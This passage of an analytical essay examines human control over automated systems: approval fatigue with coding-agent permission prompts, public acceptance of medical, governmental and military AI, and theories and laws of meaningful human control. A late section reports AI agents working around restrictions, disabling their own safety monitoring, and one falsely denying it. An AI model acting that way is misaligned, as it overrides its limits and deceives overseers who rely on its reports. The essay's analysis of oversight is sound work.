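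The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If 99 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99 of the 100. Users may also reject a plan just because they would prefer a different approach, and it is easier to tell whether a plan is what they want than whether a line of code is dangerous.

In a more convincing experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since more than four out of five testers approved the command even when they had seen few other requests. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of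 their own at risk, so programmers may be more careful with their own projects.

Users can easily fall into the habit of approving an agent's requests without reading them. Suppose a programmer gets 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. If she reads every request, she will find a harmful one about once every ten days. Approving a request without reading it saves her a few seconds and almost never does harm. She may still feel in control because she can refuse any request, but she has stopped checking what she approves.

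Asking less often can then protect her better. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of them harmful. If it asks about all 100 and she has become as inattentive as the testers were late in a session, she has a 5% chance of stopping the harmful one. Now suppose it asks only about the ten actions it rates riskiest, and these include the harmful one 90% of the time. If she notices it as often as the testers did early on (17%), her chance of stopping it is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. That is still poor, and the improvement depends on how well the agent picks out the risky actions.

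Anthropic has gone further and largely stopped asking users to approve actions. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans start in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both the program and a tester would have raised the share to 89.6%. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and it recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves.

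Many users had already stopped approving actions before the change. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off by choice. This shows that people who knew the tool well and were tired of the interruptions were willing to do without one kind of control. Future usage figures will be harder to interpret because many people never change a default setting. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps too, where many users have never written code and have had much less practice judging what an agent should be allowed to do.

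## When someone else holds the control: doctors, officials and soldiers

Many people are subject to automated decisions they can't change. If a computer calculates a man's housing benefit, he can't adjust the amount. An official may be able to, but she decides whether to do so.

Some of the usual reasons for wanting control don't apply to him, because he has no decision to make and contributes nothing that could make the result feel partly his. He might still want the official to be in charge because she could correct a mistake or because a person's involvement reassures him. He may also have reasons that someone using a forecasting tool wouldn't. Perhaps he wants somebody to consider his particular circumstances, or thinks it unfair for a machine to judge him. He may also want to know who will answer for a wrong decision.

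Another person's control over an automated system can sometimes replace one's own. In the hiring experiment by Zysk, Markus and colleagues, people who read that an experienced colleague had checked an AI system's recommendations followed them about as closely as people who had set the system's priorities themselves. The participants were all doing the hiring, and the researchers did not ask what job applicants would have thought.

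Willingness is also harder to measure when people have little choice. A patient can refuse a treatment or see another doctor, but someone claiming benefits can't go to another benefits office. Studies of government therefore tend to measure whether people think a decision is fair or legitimate, not whether they would use the system. Surveys about weapons usually sample citizens of countries that might use them and leave out the people who might be attacked.

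### Patients and their doctors

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found through a series of experiments that people were less likely to use healthcare when an AI system provided it. They would also pay less for it and responded less to differences in how well providers performed. People showed this reluctance in both real and hypothetical choices.

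Their explanation is "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is different about a particular patient. For example, a woman whose blood pressure has always been low may fear that a program will treat an average reading as healthy, when her own doctor would notice that it had risen. People who considered themselves more unusual were more reluctant to use medical AI.

Longoni and colleagues report that people were no longer reluctant to use medical AI when its care was described as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. The patient gained no control over the AI in any of these cases, although the last result resembles the effect of giving users control. Describing the care as personalised removed the reluctance without putting a doctor in charge, so patients may want a doctor to decide mainly because they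 expect a doctor to pay attention to them as individuals.

When a doctor keeps the decision, the patient also gets the doctor's training, conversation and someone to complain about, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these. According to a summary by NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi works, the reluctance disappeared when the automated provider offered additional input from a physician. Some patients may care more about whether a doctor has looked at their case than about who has the final say.

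In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge clarify that people resist medical AI when everything else is equal. People weigh this resistance against other considerations, so a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh it. The reluctance may also have changed since 2019. Patients can now describe their circumstances to a chatbot at length and get an answer that refers to those circumstances, which should reduce worries about uniqueness neglect. This wouldn't necessarily help someone who wants a doctor to take responsibility.

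The finding about care for somebody else also matters outside medicine. If people worry about uniqueness neglect mostly on their own behalf, an automated system may worry the people whose cases it decides more than it worries other citizens.

### Officials who use algorithms

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019) point out in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* that judges, analysts and policy-makers mostly use algorithms as additional tools. They argue that this combined use depends on trust from both policy-makers and the public. But more trust on one side isn't always good for the other. A judge who trusts a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending may stop questioning it, even though the defendant may have accepted the program only because a judge would question it.

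People seem to regard public decisions as more legitimate when a human oversees the algorithm. *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, from the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, describes a study in which Martin and Waldman asked people to rate short descriptions of decisions. The descriptions varied in the decision's importance, the data used, the errors that resulted and how people governed the system. People rated algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when a human was in the loop. The importance of the decision also affected how legitimate an automated decision seemed.

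It probably also matters who the human is. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied how fair people considered decisions in school admissions, refugee placement and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. People rated human decisions as less fair in policing than in the other settings. This may be because some people distrust the police. If so, putting an officer in charge of the algorithm would reassure them less than putting a teacher in charge of admissions.

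This makes general polls hard to apply. In an October 2026 poll, the vast majority of Americans said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A respondent could agree with that and still object strongly to the particular people who would have control.

### Review before the decision or appeal after it

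An official can check all of an algorithm's decisions before they take effect, or only those that someone objects to afterwards. Both arrangements give a human authority over the algorithm, but they have different consequences for the people affected.

Suppose a bank's algorithm approves 60 of 100 loan applications, and an employee who reviews its decisions would reverse one in ten, approvals and refusals alike. If she reviews all 100 before the decisions go out, six people lose their loans and four gain one, which leaves 58 approvals. If she hears appeals instead, only rejected applicants have a reason to appeal. If all 40 do, four succeed and the total rises to 64. If only ten do, one succeeds and the total is 61. Applicants as a group therefore get more loans under appeals, and the employee reads at most 40 cases instead of 100. The bank may like appeals less, because she might have been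 right to stop those six loans.

Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) tested when people prefer to have human review. Their conference poster, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, shares its main title with the 2018 paper on adjustable forecasts. In the first study, 295 people imagined applying for a bank loan and chose between human review before the decision and human review on appeal. They preferred review before the decision, although an appeal could only have helped them.

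In the second study, with 974 people, Xia and colleagues told some participants that a human's revision could turn a refusal into an approval or an approval into a refusal. This explanation shifted preferences towards appeals. The size of the shift depended slightly on whether a human or an algorithm made the first decision, a difference that accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. Some people seem to have thought of human review as protection without considering that it could also lose them a loan.

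But people can have good reasons to want review before a decision is made. An appeal takes time, and winning one three months later doesn't help someone pay this month's rent. People also have to know that they can appeal, and those with the least time or confidence may be the least likely to do it. A loan scenario in a survey leaves out most of these difficulties. Xia and colleagues didn't study government decisions, where these difficulties are likely to be worse because the claimant can't go elsewhere in the meantime.

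Besides saving work, appeals can give officials information that the algorithm lacked, for instance that the income on file came from a job the person appealing has since lost. The official then has a reason to override this decision and leave the next one alone. In the Zurich forecasting experiment, people who changed an algorithm's recommendations had no such extra information, and they often changed the wrong ones. An official who reviews every case beforehand may also have only the file the algorithm used, and after approving hundreds of correct decisions she may stop reading carefully, as the users of programming agents did.

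Appeals work only when people can see that something has gone wrong and there is still time to correct it. A refused loan meets both conditions, but a scan that a program has wrongly cleared doesn't, because the patient goes home believing that she is well. A doctor has to review the scan before she is given the result, because a later review may come too late.

### Drones with and without a pilot

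With weapons, too, any human check has to come before the decision takes effect. A pilot chooses the target of a remotely operated drone, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has launched it.

In a 2016 experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked Americans about autonomous weapons and varied what they read first. Among those given no extra context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Charli Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Others read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or be more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

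Carpenter objected that Horowitz had described possible benefits but no drawbacks, such as robots that malfunction or kill civilians. On this view, the experiment showed that leading questions change answers, not that the public's moral objections are weak. Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and that the experiment was meant to test how firm the opposition was. Politicians will cite such benefits in a real debate, so it is useful to know that doing so can raise support. But Carpenter is right that an experiment with only favourable or neutral descriptions can't show how far support would fall after a widely reported accident.

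Horowitz also pointed out that someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whether or not a human is in charge. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion*, avoided this problem by having people choose between two drones that would carry out the same strike. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations force about to attack a suspected insurgent training camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone whose pilot would choose the target or one whose program would choose it. Different groups read different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

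| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

The first figure is published, and the others are estimates from the published odds ratios. A share of 7% means odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. In the equal-risk group the odds were 2.01 times as high, or 0.151, which is a share of 13%. The odds then rose by a factor of 10.24 for a somewhat lower risk, and by a further factor of 1.24 for a much lower one. The last increase could be due to chance.

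People evidently wanted a pilot partly because they expected a pilot to make fewer mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 people who were told nothing specific about the risk estimated it, on average, at 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But that can't be the whole reason, because about 87% still chose the pilot when the stated risks were equal. About a third did so even when the program was much less likely to hit civilians, so they either didn't believe the figures or would accept more civilian deaths to keep a human in charge. One participant wrote that killing people "needs to be done by human hands".

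Accountability mattered less than one might expect. Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killing of civilians, but they were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to prefer it. Rosendorf and colleagues note that mentioning the officers' accountability may not have eased such concerns enough. The villagers might also care more about who answers for a mistake than the American respondents do.

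Uniqueness neglect doesn't easily explain these answers, because people objected to autonomous drones that put them in no danger, whereas patients stopped minding medical AI when it would treat somebody else. Some people probably object on moral grounds. Using two large American election surveys, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found in *Morally opposed* that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common, but that some attitudes depended on results, especially on whether the weapons would protect civilians. The drone experiment suggests a similar mixture, since many people change their choice when the program is safer but a substantial minority don't.

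### Polls on autonomous weapons

Carpenter's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) found that 26% of Americans supported autonomous weapons at least somewhat, mostly because they wanted to protect troops. According to Rosendorf and colleagues, about 55% were opposed. Military personnel, veterans and their families were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. Soldiers may know more about how such systems fail, and they would be giving up control they now have.

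Later polls also found more opposition than support. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) reports that 61% of people in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons in December 2018, while 22% supported them. The research company Ipsos carried out the poll for a campaign to ban the weapons. In a 2018 survey by Brookings, an American research institute, 30% supported developing AI for warfare. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports that support rose to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Like the troop protection in Horowitz's experiment, a rival's weapons make people more willing to accept a machine without giving anyone more control over it.

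The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three uses involved lethal force and three didn't, and the degree of automation varied within each set. In every country, people rated lowest an AI-controlled defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Among the lethal uses, support was highest when AI identified possible targets for later air strikes and lower when it suggested attacks during combat.

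Automation made less difference when nobody would die. People rated an AI system that controls drones to disrupt enemy communications almost as favourably as one that analyses satellite images. This suggests that their concern about losing human control was mainly about machines that kill. However, the defence system was the only one described as working without human intervention and also the only one in which the AI itself did the killing, so the survey can't show how much each feature lowered its rating.

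Even the defence system wasn't especially unpopular. Its average rating fell below 4, the middle of a seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. These ratings can't be compared with the 61% opposition of 2018 because the questions were too different. A system that defends against enemy units on a battlefield sounds more acceptable than a weapon that hunts for people to kill, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive version would have met stronger moral objections. They didn't survey people in Ukraine or other active war zones.

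People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers better than their moral view of autonomous weapons did. Those who thought AI would benefit society rated the six uses more favourably overall. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control made almost no difference to the overall rating. It did lower ratings of the autonomous defence system, but those ratings were about four times as strongly linked to thinking AI would benefit society.

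### Whether the person in charge catches mistakes

If people accept a machine because a human is in charge of it, they need that human to notice when the machine is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how two groups use a machine's advice: 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and had also been to university.

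In each round, participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

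Those percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates, after adjusting for other differences, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The difference in rates remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

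Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. But they may have counted rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, because their total is about as many rounds as one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. A cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would then count as having rejected correct advice, so the figures may be weak evidence of distrust of AI.

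The experiment gives some reason to think that trained people are better at resisting a machine's mistakes, though it doesn't show whether either group wants autonomous weapons. Resisting those mistakes is harder in real conditions. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used an AI system called Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. People in charge can also make things worse by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

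### From users to everyone else

The effect found among users seems to extend to third parties, at least in direction. Patients, citizens and survey respondents are generally more accepting of a machine when a human keeps the decision. But the evidence that they value control in itself is weaker than for users. Patients also accepted a machine when promised that it would treat them as individuals, and many Americans preferred a program to a drone pilot when the program would hit fewer civilians. Support for the program rose from about 13% to 61%, twice the usual gain from letting forecasters adjust a model. This resembles the investment experiment in which people gave up the final say for a higher profit, except that here the benefit went to strangers.

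Some of these studies varied how much of the decision a human kept, but they don't show how little control would be enough. Permission to make tiny changes was enough for many forecasters, since even a small adjustment gave them something to do. Patients might react differently to a doctor who could alter an AI's diagnosis only slightly, because a small change helps a patient only if it can correct the mistake she is worried about.

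Third parties also can't see how the human uses that power. A programmer can notice that she has stopped reading an agent's requests, but a benefit claimant who reads that "an official reviews every decision" can't tell whether the official spends ten minutes on his case or ten seconds. If claimants are reassured either way, a government can gain public acceptance with reviews that correct almost no errors.

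An experiment could test this by telling claimants how long the official spends on each case and how often she changes the result. If they became much less accepting when they learned that she takes ten seconds, that would suggest they had wanted a real safeguard and assumed they were getting one. If their answers stayed the same, the presence of a human would matter to them more than what the human does.

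## From feeling in control to meaningful human control

Research on people's willingness to use automated systems mostly concerns the control they believe they or somebody else has. Lawyers, campaigners and philosophers more often ask whether a system is under "meaningful human control", meaning that someone actually directs it and can answer for what it does. Users can feel in charge or helpless whether or not a system is under such control.

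### A phrase from the debate on weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, was responding to a government promise that weapons would always remain under human control, which it thought too vague. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had argued that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based solely on its own sensors, provided its control system correctly applied the laws of war.

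Someone always decides something about how an autonomous weapon operates, even if only where and when to switch it on. If that were enough, a promise of human control would rule out no weapons. Article 36 therefore set out what control requires in each attack. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the results. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must mean more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

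Some weapons already fire automatically, such as ship-mounted systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Supporters of these systems argue that the crew keep control by understanding the sensors and deciding where and for how long to use the weapons. Article 36 objected that the government had never explained how tight these limits on place and time must be. Article 36 also argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes several attacks that each need fresh consideration.

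As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people often left out the words "over individual attacks". According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, this led some to interpret it as control over the weapon system, others as control over its critical functions, and others as control over each attack. A commander who switches on a weapon for a week and lets it choose its targets might have control over the system but not over each attack.

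### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define meaningful human control in a way that engineers could design for. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a powerful drug may fail the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the way people decide and act, and they adapt both tests to it.

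Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To do that, it must also register the relevant facts. For this part they borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a weapon has to detect whether children are near a target. It tracks that fact if both of these statements are true:

if children were present, the system would report children

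if no children were present, the system would not report children

Both concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The relevant reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. A driverless car can track the reasons of the public authorities that make the traffic rules, and it should ignore a passenger who thinks it's fine to run red lights at night. Engineers can also meet the condition by changing the car's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control on roads that keep cyclists in a separate lane.

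The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold her responsible for the system. She needn't be in control when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

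Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one requirement, so nobody who is in a position to prevent a disaster feels obliged to.

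Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, for the military advantage, may have meaningful control over it, and that is why she is to blame. People can also disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and the theory alone doesn't settle this. For example, an employer may want a hiring system to save time, while applicants want it to give them a fair hearing.

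### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work towards. Their examples are a partly automated car and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

A team should first specify where the system may operate, in moral as well as technical terms. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather that a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would have them also specify the values at stake, such as safety or the freedom that a car gives to older people. The second property is that people and machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. A driver is in danger if she believes the car is steering when its software has left the steering to her.

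The third property concerns the people in charge. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems, which one can write as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. The right to overrule a machine is therefore not enough for meaningful control. A manager with the final say over hiring may simply approve the program's recommendations, and a driver who is allowed to take over from an automated car may no longer know what is happening on the road.

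By this rule, having a steering wheel can leave someone worse off. A robotaxi passenger can't steer, has no authority to steer and isn't responsible for a crash, so ability, authority and responsibility match. A driver who supervises a partly automated car has both authority and responsibility, but if she has two seconds to react to a failure, she doesn't have the ability.

The fourth property is an explicit link between what the system does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know that they are responsible for that decision, even if a machine carries it out. After an accident, investigators should be able to identify the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more than the original tracing condition, because people must record their decisions.

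### Felt control and actual control

A person's felt control and actual control can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| | Little actual control | Considerable actual control |
|---|---|---|
| Feels in control | A forecaster who may change each forecast by 2 percentiles | A shop's buyer who can keep a new car part that an algorithm would remove |
| Doesn't feel in control | A passenger in a car with no steering wheel | An engineer who sets a weapon's limits but thinks that only its users make decisions |

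Advocates of human control usually have in mind a case like the buyer's, in which a person has information that the algorithm lacks and can act on it. But the buyers in the car-parts experiment lowered profit overall, so even people who are right to feel in control may use that control badly.

The forecaster feels involved but directs very little. If the model puts a student at the 60th percentile and she has good reason to expect the 40th, the lowest forecast she can give is the 58th, so the forecast hardly tracks her reasons. It could still be under the meaningful control of the analysts who built the model, if they understand its errors and accept responsibility for them. The risk is that her small contribution makes her seem responsible for the forecast, so that nobody asks the analysts about it.

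The passenger does not control the driving or believe that she does. Other people may control the car well, including the engineers who decide where it can drive, the staff who help it when it gets stuck and the officials who can take it off the road. Or none of them may properly understand how it will behave in fog. She could not tell the difference from the back seat, and she might be equally willing to ride in either case.

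The engineer's case shows that felt control can matter to meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if its commanders don't regard its actions as their own, even if they have strict legal duties. The same applies to an engineer who could prevent harm but sees it as somebody else's job. Tracing requires a sense of responsibility from the people who direct a system, but not from a passenger. Yet most experiments on felt control have studied users, and few have studied the people who design systems or decide to deploy them.

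A system's popularity may therefore show which row of the table its users are in, but someone has to test what the control does to identify the column.

### Does acceptance justify requiring human control?

The evidence on willingness could still support laws that require human control. An accurate diagnostic program does no good if patients refuse to use it, and patients are more accepting when a doctor makes the final decision. In a democracy, what people want from the systems used to make decisions about them is also a reason for such laws, even if human control doesn't make those decisions more accurate.

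However, small controls can persuade people to use a system without giving them power over it. If a limit of 2 percentiles attracts about as many users as a limit of 10, a company that only wants more users has no reason to offer the larger one. If lawmakers required human control only because people like it, they would have no grounds for requiring the company to do more.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because a human is supposed to catch the mistakes.

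The more a human reviewer's presence reassures people, the more harm an ineffective reviewer can do. As a hypothetical example, suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 30 of every 1,000 valid benefit claims, and an algorithm wrongly refuses 50. Officials who review the algorithm's decisions catch one error in ten, which leaves 45. If the public would have rejected the algorithm without this review, adding the review has raised the number of wrongful refusals from 30 to 45.

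Human oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Human operators who take the blame, however, protect the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to do it in confusing conditions. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' terms, the pilots had more responsibility than ability.

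One possible safeguard is to judge overseers by what they could reasonably have done. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that accountability would be clearer if people could prove they had met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. That would help a conscientious official, as long as "reasonable" accounts for the time and information she had. Otherwise, a record that she clicked "approve" could count as proof that she was in control.

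Supporters of human control can reply that its effects are testable. Tracking concerns what would happen if the facts were different, and researchers can find out by planting errors. One simple measure is

effect of the reviewer = share of wrong decisions she changes − share of right decisions she changes

A perfect reviewer scores 100 percentage points, and one whose changes are unrelated to the errors scores zero. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people changed 60% of the worst recommendations and 64% of the others, so they scored about −4. The programming testers who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands would score about 11 if they refused ordinary requests as rarely as other users do. A government could use such scores to check whether human review was a real safeguard or only a formality. Green similarly proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce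 evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review an agency's case before it could adopt the algorithm.

Another reply is that people's willingness to use a system is one legitimate aim among several. People may reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate decision because they want a person to make it, and governments often weigh accuracy against other values. But this reply holds only if people know how closely that person will look at their case.

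Refusing a system is also a form of control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues include the option to decide that an AI system is unacceptable in a particular context. A person who won't ride in a driverless car has no say over how it drives, but she decides whether to trust it with her life. If enough people refuse, the company has a reason to change the car. Uptake therefore measures how people feel and can also influence what companies build.

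This kind of control depends on having an alternative. Benefit claimants and the villagers in the drone survey have none, and a pedestrian cannot opt out of the robotaxis on her street. These people need someone else to have effective control and to answer for it, whatever the system's users think. The evidence on willingness is a good reason to offer people control, but a law that requires control to protect people like these also needs evidence that the control works.

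### Agents that go beyond their instructions

A control can also fail because the system bypasses or weakens it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its agents had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the agent had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

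The people who set those restrictions presumably believed they would hold, so, like the forecaster, they felt more in control than they were. Their mistake is harder to notice, though, because the forecaster knows that her limit is 2 percentiles, while someone who tells an agent to stay off certain websites may not find out that it visited them until something goes wrong.

In terms of tracking, the agents responded to one of their users' reasons, getting the task done, but not to the reasons for the restriction. A limit that depends on the agent's cooperation is therefore weaker than one that something else enforces, such as a bank's spending limit. After its incidents, Anthropic imposed a limit of the second kind by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

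Tracing is also harder in the OpenAI cases. One of the agents falsely denied what it had done, so investigators can't rely on an agent's own account and need records that it can't alter. Weakening the monitoring threatens those records. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The company can still accept responsibility, but tracing also requires somebody to be able to understand what the system might do.

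These cases show that a stop button or a list of forbidden actions needs the same testing as a human reviewer. An agent that behaves well when it can finish its task unhindered may behave differently when a restriction prevents it from finishing. Both companies were reporting on their own agents, often in tests, so we can't tell from these cases how often the limits set by ordinary users fail.

### What the rules require

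Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

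This is close to the third property of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, because it requires ability as well as authority. But the Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch, and being aware of a tendency doesn't necessarily prevent it. When a system identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Even then, if each would catch 14% of the errors, two working independently would catch only about 26%. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

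The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. The US Defense Department sets American policy on them in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that this needn't involve manual control of the weapon, because people can also exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use it. The directive therefore permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, although senior officials must review most of them before development and again before the armed forces can use them. It also requires realistic testing.

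Article 36's 2013 paper would require more, since a person would have to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two. They accept that a commander could control a weapon through careful planning, without approving each attack. But they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough, and warn that an official procedure doesn't guarantee this understanding. On their view, whether the American policy secures meaningful control depends more on what commanders know than on how the directive defines their role.

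At the UN, governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). It combines the American term, "judgment", with the campaigners' "control", and "context appropriate" leaves governments free to disagree about how much of either a situation needs. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says some participants wanted the draft to state that people must always keep control over a weapon's critical functions. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots argued that accountability requires meaningful human control, and that users' understanding of a system is a key part of that control. Tracing also links accountability to users' understanding.

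By August the draft had a paragraph on human judgement and control, with specific measures to put it into practice. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), singled out those measures, along with a requirement that such weapons be predictable and traceable. It is less clear how much of this remained in the final report, which the expert group adopted by consensus on September 4. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report doesn't fully reflect the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported that wording on human control had dropped out of the text.

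The adopted report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine attacks. The combination may change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say in advance what belongs to the weapon. That would also make it hard to find one person who understands the whole weapon, as tracing requires.

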